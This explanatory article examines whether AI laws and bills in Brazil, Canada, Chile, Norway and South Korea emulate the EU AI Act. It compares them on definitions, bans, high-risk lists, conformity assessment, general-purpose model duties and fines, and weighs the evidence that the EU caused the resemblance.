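# The de jure Brussels effect: foreign laws modelled on the EU AI Act

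## What the de jure Brussels effect is and how to recognise it

The Brussels effect is the European Union's power to set rules that companies and governments follow beyond its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the name and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its standards on antitrust, privacy, health and the environment without needing other countries' cooperation or international institutions. The effect takes two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no local law requires them to. In the de jure form, other jurisdictions adopt rules that resemble EU rules, at least partly because of the EU.

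The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced that the Act could "set a global standard". In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the political scientist Ben Crum (2025) treats this phrase as typical of how the EU sees its own role. Several other countries have passed or debated AI laws that look similar, but it is harder to establish whether they did so because of the EU.

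### Bradford's theory and the privacy precedent

A jurisdiction can regulate the world in this way only if five conditions hold together, as Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, explained in an interview:

- Market size: its consumer market is so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to leave.
- Regulatory capacity: it has institutions with the expertise and the powers to turn that market into leverage.
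- Stringency: its politicians are willing to set strict rules.
- Inelastic target: the rules attach to something that cannot move away. Consumers stay put, whereas capital can leave for a laxer country.
- Non-divisibility: companies find it easier or cheaper to run one version of a product worldwide than to keep a separate one for the EU.

These conditions explain what companies do, but they explain much less about why a parliament would copy a law. Bradford gives other reasons for that. Local companies that already comply with EU rules may lobby for the same rules at home. EU law is also a convenient template because it is precise, available in many languages and accompanied by offers of technical help, so a country with few specialists can in effect outsource the drafting. She adds that governments are comfortable doing this only where their citizens regard the EU as a good example.

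The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, raised expectations that EU rules on AI would also spread abroad. Companies such as Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and Crum names California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law among the statutes it inspired. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI, as Siegmann and Anderljung note in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the most detailed forecast of the AI Act's influence abroad. Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier".

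The GDPR is an imperfect precedent for the AI Act. It lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission, the EU's executive, judges adequate, so governments could benefit from copying it. Japan tightened its privacy rules and then received such a decision. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. There is also some doubt about how much of the copying the EU caused. Siegmann and Anderljung note that some scholars trace the spread of European privacy norms to Convention 108, a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The treaty predates the EU's first data protection law and influenced it. If the source of the copying is disputed even for privacy law, it will be more disputed for AI law.

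### The AI Act in six features

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI largely as a product that must meet technical requirements before it enters the market, and it imposes heavier duties on riskier uses. Any foreign law can be compared with it on six features. The table shows both the adopted text and the Commission's April 2021 proposal, because a country that started drafting before 2024 had only EU drafts to copy.

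| Feature | Commission's proposal, 2021 | AI Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Software that uses any of the techniques on an annexed list | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, real-time biometric identification by police in public places | A longer list of eight, with social scoring off limits to private bodies too |
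| High-risk list | AI in certain regulated products, plus uses in eight sensitive areas | The same structure, with an exemption for minor tasks |
| Conformity assessment | Before the system goes on the market | Before the system goes on the market |
| General-purpose AI models | No specific duties | Duties for all providers, and more for models with systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher |

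The definition is the weakest evidence of the six. The Act's final wording closely follows a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised in 2023, so a foreign law that matches the Act here may have drawn on the OECD directly.

The prohibited practices added in 2024 include predicting crime from a person's profile alone, scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, added an explicit ban on systems that generate sexual content without consent, which The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reported when negotiators struck the deal.

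BAHR's *The EU AI Act*, a guide from a Norwegian law firm, describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs independent certification, such as a medical device or a lift. Or it may be used in one of eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task or double-checks a human decision, and does not profile individuals. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

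Before anyone sells or uses a system, the provider must also show that it meets these requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider carries it out itself, but an outside body assesses products that already needed outside certification. The procedure comes from EU product safety law, and Marco Almada and Anca Radu blame this origin for weak protection of fundamental rights.

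Legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, only during the negotiations. Every provider of such a model has to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider then also has to test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

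The top fine in the table applies to prohibited practices. For most other breaches the ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Much of this is not yet in operation. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for the eight sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to August 2028. As BAHR points out, it did not change the classification itself. Any government that has already copied the high-risk chapter therefore did so before seeing it in operation.

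### Four channels from Brussels to a foreign statute

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels by which EU rules on AI could enter foreign law.

The channel they consider most influential is voluntary adoption of the blueprint, in which a government copies the EU's law because it expects that doing so will serve its own goals. Political scientists call this learning if the copying follows good results elsewhere, and imitation if it comes before any results are in. The AI Act's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so any copying of them so far is imitation. This channel works best when the problem is already on the other country's agenda, the EU moves first, and the EU promotes its solution.

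EU ideas can also spread through multilateral bodies. The Ethics Guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019 clearly influenced the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries signed. The EU has also long had influence in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but the two authors suspect that it has less over AI standards, because the United States and China both treat these as a matter of national security.

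Firms that already comply with EU rules may also lobby for similar laws elsewhere. A multinational that follows EU rules everywhere bears costs that its purely domestic rivals avoid, so it has a motive to press other governments to adopt the same rules. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 Brookings essay by Alex Engler, gives this as part of the reason privacy laws spread. The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence for it. Siegmann and Anderljung looked for cases and found only one clear example, the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), under which companies publish the results of their environmental policies. Companies in the scheme allied with the green movement to spread it, and in 1996 ISO adopted a standard copied from it, ISO 14001. But that standard is voluntary, not a foreign law. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft have all called for an American privacy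 law like the GDPR, but Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell whether the companies had done any real lobbying for one.

The last channel is conditionality, where the EU makes a benefit such as easier market access depend on a foreign country having equivalent rules. The GDPR's adequacy decisions work this way. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this channel implausible for the AI Act, whose draft, when they studied it, had no equivalence clause.

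They used these channels to make a forecast in August 2022, almost two years before the Act was final, and warned that the de jure effect was even harder to predict than the de facto one. They expected other countries to copy the requirements for high-risk systems more readily than the Act's overall structure, since many countries seemed likely to regulate AI sector by sector. They saw a "decent chance" that liberal democracies in particular would prohibit some of the same practices, because people there also worry about how governments use AI. They thought the US federal government was unlikely to copy the Act. If it did, states such as California would probably do so first, and companies there might then ask the federal government for a single national rule.

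China seemed to them more likely than the United States to model a law on the EU's, because it had often adapted EU laws, in areas from chemicals to mergers. But they did not expect the Chinese government to restrain its own surveillance, and they noted that Chinese regulators were already ahead of the EU on recommendation algorithms and so had less to learn from it.

### Telling influence from coincidence

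Siegmann and Anderljung count a foreign law's resemblance to the AI Act as a de jure effect only if the EU's actions helped cause it, since two governments with the same problem may reach the same rule independently. They think this is especially likely for AI, where everyone is facing similar questions at about the same time. To check for causation, they suggest looking at who moved first and tracing the particular path by which the EU could have influenced the law.

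Timing can rule the EU out as the originator of a rule. California passed a law in 2018 that required certain bots to identify themselves, three years before the Commission proposed its own rule for chatbots, so Siegmann and Anderljung would call the spread of such rules a "California Effect". But a foreign law that predates the AI Act's adoption may still owe a good deal to a draft, since politicians abroad were discussing the Act long before it was adopted.

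Statements by the drafters are more direct evidence. Ma Xiuhong, a former Chinese vice minister of commerce, said that China had "borrowed many experiences of European Competition Law" for its antimonopoly law, which leaves little doubt about the EU's influence. The evidence is usually weaker. The rapporteur of a Brazilian AI bill called the EU's efforts its main inspiration, yet the bill took a much more sectoral approach than the EU's. Politicians have reasons to cite a prestigious model, and a citation does not show which provisions, if any, came from it.

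The remaining evidence is the wording, and the six features differ in how much they can prove. Any ministry might decide on its own that riskier uses of AI deserve stricter rules, or that police should not scan every face in a crowd. It is much less likely to arrive independently at the same eight sensitive areas, or at a threshold of exactly 10²⁵ operations. The more arbitrary the shared detail, the better the evidence of emulation, meaning deliberate copying or adaptation, provided that the detail did not come from a common source such as the OECD. Differences from the final AI Act do not rule out emulation, since a bill with a 6% fine and no chapter on general-purpose models may be a close copy of the 2021 proposal.

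### What does not count as copying

People use "Brussels effect" loosely, and the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four of its meanings. One is extraterritorial application, where an EU law binds people outside the EU for actions that have effects inside it. Another is legislative emulation, where a foreign parliament adopts significant parts of the EU's law. Companies may also adopt EU rules voluntarily, which is Bradford's de facto effect. And EU standards may enter international agreements, which countries then implement at home.

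Greenleaf calls all of these de jure except the corporate kind. Extraterritorial application does not count as copying the AI Act, however, because it involves no action by a foreign legislature. Emulation is the core case. Laws that implement an international agreement are marginal cases, because the EU's influence on them is, as Greenleaf puts it, "at one remove".

Norway shows why the distinction matters. It has no AI law yet, but the AI Act already has extraterritorial reach there. According to BAHR, a Norwegian asset manager falls under the Act if it uses an AI system to make an investment decision for a fund in the EU. Norway also plans its own statute that will closely match the Act, but this is not free copying either. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), with Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Norwegian Government's *New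 legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* describes the continuous incorporation of single-market legislation as a prerequisite for taking part.

The process has been slow despite the obligation. The government sent out a draft in June 2025 and wanted the law in force by late summer 2026, but it missed that target. On 30 October 2026 it opened a further consultation, on the EU's July changes to the Act. Teige (2026) notes in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that Norway had no vote on those changes. In mid-November the AI Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement, and the Norwegian law still had no set date, according to a ministry note in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

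When Norway's law comes, it will probably score higher on the six features than almost any other outside the EU, but it will be very little evidence of the Act's appeal. A possible exception is any part that Norway adopts without being required to. MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* reported that the country's data protection authority has recommended adopting even the parts of the Act that EEA rules do not cover. Norway has no duty to adopt those parts, so if its parliament does, those provisions would be emulation.

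## Brazil, Canada and Chile: bills with an EU-style design

On 10 December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force, Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill with a similar design. Bill 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and attaches extra duties to others. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has yet to vote on it. A comparable Canadian bill died in January 2025, and Chile's government introduced one in 2024.

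### Where Brazil's bill came from

The Chamber had already passed a very different AI bill in 2021. According to a committee report by Gomes (2024), the senator who steered the later legislation through the Senate, the 2021 bill has ten articles, which define AI, list principles and leave regulation to the bodies in charge of each sector. Siegmann and Anderljung reported that this bill's rapporteur named the EU as its main inspiration. However, a deputy had introduced it in 2020, a year before the Commission published its proposal, and it has no list of high-risk uses or prohibited practices.

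In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a committee of jurists to draft a replacement. A judge from one of Brazil's highest courts chaired the committee, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. According to Gomes, the jurists worked from 30 March to 7 December that year. They heard 54 speakers at twelve hearings, received 103 written submissions and held a two-day international seminar, with panels on how other countries regulate AI and on risk-based techniques. Their report was more than 900 pages long and ended with a draft law. Pacheco used most of that draft in the bill he introduced in May 2023.

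Two law firms, writing for clients and from outside the drafting process, linked the bill to EU law. Campos Thomaz's memo *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) described it as largely inspired by European legislation and noted that the jurists had studied foreign laws. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) called it "modeled on the EU AI Act". *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) instead explains the bill mainly through Brazilian debates about rights and risk. Zanatta and Rielli were closer to the drafting, as their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the jurists' text.

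### The Senate's text and the six features

Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, quotes several articles of the text that the Senate passed. Zanatta and Rielli give more detail, but they describe the version that a Senate committee approved five days earlier. The table draws on both sources.

| Feature | Senate's bill, December 2024 | Closest EU text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | A machine-based system that processes data to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | AI Act as adopted, or the OECD definition behind it |
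| Prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, some crime prediction, social scoring by public authorities, real-time biometric identification in public places, child sexual abuse material, autonomous weapons | A mixture of the 2021 proposal and the adopted Act; neither contains the last two |
| High-risk list | Twelve uses, which touch all eight EU areas | Mostly the 2021 proposal |
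| Conformity assessment | An optional check of the risk level, then a compulsory impact assessment for high-risk systems | A loose match with either |
| General-purpose AI models | Definitions, a concept of systemic risk and some extra duties | AI Act as adopted |
| Maximum fine | R$50 million (about €8 million) or 2% of turnover | Neither |

The strongest evidence of copying is the bill's vocabulary. The term for a human being in Brazilian law is *pessoa natural*, and several clauses of the bill use it. The clauses on crime prediction that CGI.br quotes, however, use *pessoas singulares*, the term lawyers use in Portugal and the standard one in the EU's Portuguese translations. One of these clauses covers systems that predict the occurrence or recurrence of a real or potential offence from profiles of individuals, which is nearly word for word an entry on the Commission's high-risk list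 of 2021. It is hard to see how this could happen unless somebody worked from the EU's text. The clauses are a literal example of Bradford's point about EU law as a multilingual template.

The copying also left a contradiction. The bill bans systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to judge whether they will commit crimes, but also lists crime prediction from personal profiles among the high-risk uses, which are legal. The adopted AI Act avoids this by banning only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits and treating other such assessments as high-risk. CGI.br wants the Chamber to delete crime prediction from the high-risk list. The contradiction plausibly arose because the drafters revised the bans as the EU's negotiations progressed but left the older high-risk list largely unchanged.

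Other details point to the 2021 proposal. The Brazilian ban on social scoring covers only public authorities, as the Commission's did. The high-risk list includes software that lets police search large datasets for patterns of crime, which the Commission also proposed but the adopted Act leaves out. The Brazilian and Commission lists both include the dispatch of firefighters and medical help. Pacheco's original bill also provided for a public database of high-risk systems, as the Commission's proposal did.

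The bill is weaker than the EU's text in some places. It bans real-time biometric identification in public places but, like the EU's text, lets police use it to look for victims and missing people, respond to grave threats to life, and deal with serious crimes. Brazilian police may use it to catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, whereas the threshold was at least three years in the Commission's proposal and is at least four in the adopted Act. They may also use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants. CGI.br objects that a system can find one wanted person only by scanning everyone who passes, so the exceptions leave little of the ban. It cites a count of 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian policing, which could cover 87 million people.

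Pacheco's original bill followed the AI Act in classifying credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate dropped the rule from its final text under domestic pressure. One senator had proposed removing it, and another later proposed restoring it with an exception for detecting financial fraud that matches the one in the adopted Act. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison of the two regimes by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, predicts that the Chamber will revisit the question.

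The bill differs most from the Act in what a company must do before selling a system. An AI developer "may" do a preliminary assessment of whether its system is banned, high-risk or neither. CGI.br calls it contradictory to make this optional, since every other duty depends on the result, and wants the assessment to be compulsory. Developers and users of high-risk systems must then assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and publish the conclusions, subject to trade secrets. The bill mentions conformity assessment procedures, but the impact assessment is its main tool.

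The rules on general-purpose models came late, as they did in the EU. The jurists finished a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the original bill had no chapter on such models. The 2024 text defines general-purpose and generative systems separately. It describes systemic risk in terms of harm to fundamental rights and does not use the Act's computing threshold. Zanatta and Rielli report that the Senate committee made a last-moment change, removing a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before commercial release.

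### What is Brazilian about it

The bill's chapter on the rights of people affected by AI systems gives everyone the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of its decision, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation for some high-risk decisions, but otherwise it mainly imposes duties on companies and leaves individual rights to the GDPR and other laws. Barbieri Advogados regard the rights chapter as Brazil's main innovation, but doubt that the country's young data protection authority could enforce it soon. Brazil enacted its data protection law in 2018, and the first significant penalty came in 2023.

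Like the EU's rules, the bill's copyright rules require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, but they go much further. Rights holders can forbid the use of their works. Developers that use them must pay, and rights holders can negotiate collectively. The payments go only to holders who live in Brazil, and non-commercial research bodies, libraries and museums are exempt. This part of the bill owes more to Brazilian musicians and actors than to the EU. The singer Marisa Monte called for clear rules, and Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres signed a letter to the senators.

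A network of existing regulators for health, telecommunications, aviation, banking and other sectors would enforce the bill. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate them and cover activities that have no regulator of their own. The drafters first wanted a central authority, but dropped the idea in mid-2024 after businesses resisted a concentration of power. In the EU, the AI Office mainly supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest of the AI Act, so Zanatta and Rielli overstate the difference when they contrast Brazil's network with a centralised EU model built around the AI Office.

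The drafters probably took the fines from Brazilian law too. Dannemann Siemsen's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate* gives the maximum as R$50 million or 2% of turnover, and Barbieri Advogados specify that this means turnover in Brazil, not worldwide as in the AI Act. Brazil's data protection law contains the same two figures.

### Two years in the Chamber of Deputies

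Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* reports that senators approved the bill without a recorded count and that three of them spoke against it. Some later accounts call the vote unanimous, but only the Senate committee's vote was. The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, and a special committee there held twelve hearings between May and September.

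The bill then faced a constitutional problem, because it came from a senator and gave new powers to the ANPD. In Brazil, only the executive may propose laws that create administrative structures or give new tasks to federal bodies. To fix this, the government sent Congress a complementary bill in December 2025 that sets up the regulatory network and names the ANPD as its coordinator, and Congress has to reconcile the two texts.

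The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, agreed to a final report on 19 May 2026 and a vote on 27 May, but missed both dates. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the approaching elections. In June, Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still writing his report and that Motta had made a vote conditional on an understanding with the Senate. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the matter until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). As of 1 October, 37 other proposals were attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro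 de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The elections did not end the deadlock. On 23 November the columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, described the bill as stalled and blamed an organised group of deputies allied with the technology companies. He thinks the companies want to postpone the vote for as long as possible, then remove the bill's substance and leave the difficult questions to later regulation. His specific examples, such as the letters that industry associations handed out to deputies, concern a separate bill on competition in digital markets, so he gives less evidence of the campaign against the AI bill. Still, his explanation fits the repeated postponements. If the Chamber amends the bill, the Senate must vote on it again.

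Sector regulators have already begun to set rules for AI. The telecommunications regulator adopted eight binding principles in April 2025. In February 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine issued rules that give doctors the final decision on every diagnosis and bar AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient. According to TozziniFreire, the ANPD is also running supervised trials with three companies. Brazil is therefore regulating AI sector by sector for now, much as the 2021 bill envisaged.

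### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" systems. It required the people responsible for such a system to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, check that their measures worked, publish a plain-language description, and notify the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so it had no equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses.

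It had no list of prohibited practices either, but it created criminal offences, such as knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that goes on to cause serious harm. The highest fine was C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In a companion document published in March 2023, the government said it had aligned AIDA's approach with texts including the EU's AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST. This is direct evidence from the drafters of EU influence, but the EU was only one of several influences they named.

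The resemblance grew in November 2023, when the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee a set of amendments, which he presented partly as bringing the bill closer to the EU's. They defined seven classes of high-impact system: employment decisions, access to services, biometrics, the moderation of online content, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. Five of these have a clear counterpart among the EU's eight areas. The amendments left out the other three, which are education, migration and critical infrastructure, and included content moderation, which the EU's list does not cover. They also added duties for general-purpose systems while the EU was still negotiating its own. The order of events and the minister's stated purpose both suggest EU influence, although the wording was much further from the AI Act than that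 of Brazil's bill.

Parliament never voted on the amendments. On 6 January 2025 the governor general prorogued Parliament at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, which ended the session, and Bill C-27 lapsed along with AIDA. Commentary from later in 2025 that lists AIDA as pending is wrong. After the April election the new government appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that Canada would emphasize warnings and regulation less and the economic benefits of AI more. He did not plan to bring AIDA back in its old form.

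### Chile

Greenleaf gives Chile as the example of a legislature emulating the AI Act to a significant extent. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced the bill in May 2024, when the final wording of the Act was already public, so its drafters had more to copy than the Brazilian jurists did. The bill's design fits Greenleaf's description. It divides AI systems into four classes, closely following the way the Commission usually presents the Act: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and no evident risk. Companies would classify their systems themselves and would not need a certificate from the authorities before selling them. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

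### What an unpassed bill can prove

Strictly speaking, a bill that never becomes law is not a de jure Brussels effect, because no jurisdiction has adopted the rule. It can still be good evidence that the EU influenced its drafters. The borrowed Portuguese wording in Brazil's bill shows this influence more clearly than a loosely similar statute would. But influencing drafters is much easier than getting a law passed. A single senator can introduce a bill based on a foreign model, while passing it takes a majority willing to accept its burdens and resist the companies that oppose it. Counting bills together with statutes therefore overstates how far the AI Act has spread.

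A bill's failure is also ambiguous evidence. AIDA lapsed because a session of Parliament ended, so its lapse is not evidence against its design. Solomon's decision not to revive it is closer to a rejection. In Brazil the delay has several causes, and two of the main obstacles, payment for copyrighted works and the powers of the ANPD, are not rules that the drafters took from the EU. The Chamber could still pass a law that keeps the bans and the high-risk duties. It could also remove most of them, in which case the Senate's 2024 text would be a poor guide to what Brazil adopted.

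## South Korea and other jurisdictions that passed AI laws

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a general AI law, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Choi (2025), in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, counts it as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's. It was the first to apply in full, since the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply. Peru, Vietnam and the US state of Colorado have also passed AI laws, but Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

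### What the Korean law requires

The Act leaves many details to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which issued an enforcement decree and guidelines in the week the Act took effect. The table covers the Act and the decree. It includes the labelling of AI-generated content in addition to the six features.

| Feature | South Korea's law | Closest EU text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | A system that infers predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying autonomy and adaptability | AI Act as adopted, or the OECD definition behind it |
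| Prohibited practices | None | Neither |
| High-risk list | Ten areas of "high-impact" AI, which the government can extend by decree | A loose match with either |
| Conformity assessment | None; the provider decides whether its system is high-impact and may ask the ministry to confirm | Neither |
| General-purpose AI models | Safety duties for advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | AI Act as adopted, but with a threshold ten times higher |
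| Labelling | Advance notice to users, and marks on AI-generated content | AI Act as adopted |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won (about US$20,000) | Neither |

Under South Korea's act, an AI system is high-impact if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and operates in a listed area. Six of the EU's eight sensitive areas have at least a partial counterpart on the list, while migration and the courts do not appear by name. In *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, most entries refer to domestic statutes such as the Energy Act and the Drinking Water Management Act. The entries do not borrow the EU Act's wording, as the Portuguese text of Brazil's bill does.

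The ministry's guideline also narrows the list. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), the most detailed study of the law in English, explains that the guideline covers hiring software only if it is fully automated. The guideline sets similar limits for some public services and for the supply of electricity and water, so most systems that leave the final decision to a person fall outside the category. According to the ministry, few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars that need no human driver on standby.

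The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the EU's threshold for the most powerful systems is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶, and adopts California's. The final decree kept that figure and added two conditions: the system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be broad and significant. A company with such a system has to assess and reduce its risks, monitor for safety incidents and report the results to the minister. Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model reached the threshold and that only a few American ones probably did. The drafters knew the EU's threshold and chose a different one, so this part of the decree is not good evidence of copying from the EU.

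The labelling rules are closer to the EU's. A company must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and it must mark generative AI output. For downloadable content, a machine-readable mark is enough if it comes with a visible or audible notice. Realistic fake images, voices and videos need a mark that people can perceive. Park complains that these duties do not cover the private individuals who make most deepfakes, although the EU AI Act also exempts personal, non-professional use.

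South Korea's Act bans no use of AI outright, even though the country's civil society groups campaigned for a list of prohibited practices. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a decent chance that liberal democracies would prohibit some of the same practices as the EU, and South Korea is a counterexample.

### The grace period and the first year

The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate and fine companies only in serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

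In April 2025 Hwang Jeonga, a former scientist on the parliamentary committee responsible for AI, proposed postponing enforcement of South Korea's AI law by three years. The National Human Rights Commission objected. In September the government compromised by keeping the start date and softening only the fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). Companies have therefore had legal duties since January 2026 but little reason to fear a penalty.

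Debate in 2026 over South Korea's AI Basic Act has been about what duties it imposes and how to change them. In November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported complaints that it was still unclear who owes which duty, and that the law offers too little help to victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. The first follow-up amendments took effect on 21 July. They ask public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026).

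Members of the National Assembly introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would bring the law closer to the AI Act. One would extend the high-impact list to software that assigns and manages workers, which the EU's list already covers. Another would make AI developers responsible for machine-readable marks and the companies that build services on their systems responsible for visible ones, a split much like the EU's. On 6 November the presidential council on AI strategy decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

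### One hiring tool in Seoul and Paris

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications to one employer in Seoul and another in Paris.

In South Korea, a provider of hiring software first has to decide whether the software is high-impact. It is if it rejects applicants by itself, but probably not if a recruiter makes the final decision, in which case the high-impact duties do not apply. A provider that is unsure can ask the ministry, which under the draft decree had 30 days to answer and could extend this once by another 30. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, says that developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the ministry, but under Article 33 of the Act, asking the ministry is optional.

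The provider of a high-impact tool must have plans for managing risks and for explaining the tool's results and training data, measures to protect users, and a person to supervise the system. It must also document these steps. The draft decree required it to keep the records for five years and publish them on its website, except for trade secrets. The provider should "endeavor" to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights, but there is no penalty if it does not. No official or outside auditor checks any of this before launch.

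These measures protect the "user", who here is the employer. Park works through a similar example and shows that, under the ministry's reading of the Act, an employer that merely uses hiring software has no duties. The job applicant is an "affected person", whom only the voluntary impact assessment clearly protects. Park thinks the ministry read the Act this way to spare ordinary businesses, and its background in telecommunications, where protecting customers from carriers makes sense, may have added to the confusion. The presidential council has told the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect affected persons instead.

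In the EU, recruitment software that profiles applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025), the EU's requirements also cover data quality, automatic logs, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must complete a conformity assessment and register the software before selling it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software, and applicants significantly affected by the decision can demand an explanation.

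Under the EU AI Act, providers of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so, as in South Korea, no outside inspector checks the software before launch. Bologa contrasts South Korea's law with an EU regime in which start-ups "must pay auditors" before launch, which is true of some products, such as many medical devices, but not of hiring software. The difference before launch is that the EU provider has to show that it has met a detailed set of requirements, whereas the Korean provider has to have plans.

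The penalties differ much more. Korean fines apply to only three breaches: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative (a duty of large foreign companies), and disobeying a ministry order. The ministry would therefore first order a provider with no risk plan to correct this, and could fine it up to 30 million won only if it disobeyed. A provider in Paris could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for the same failure. Neither provider is likely to be fined for now, because South Korea's grace period is still running and the EU's rules for hiring tools start in December 2027.

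### Emulation or industrial policy?

Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that South Korea modelled its AI rules on the EU AI Act "with reduced stringency". Right after the European Commission published its proposal in 2021, the ministry's leaders asked for expert advice, and Park advised them not to follow the proposal. That July, 23 members of the National Assembly introduced one of the bills that preceded the Korean Act.

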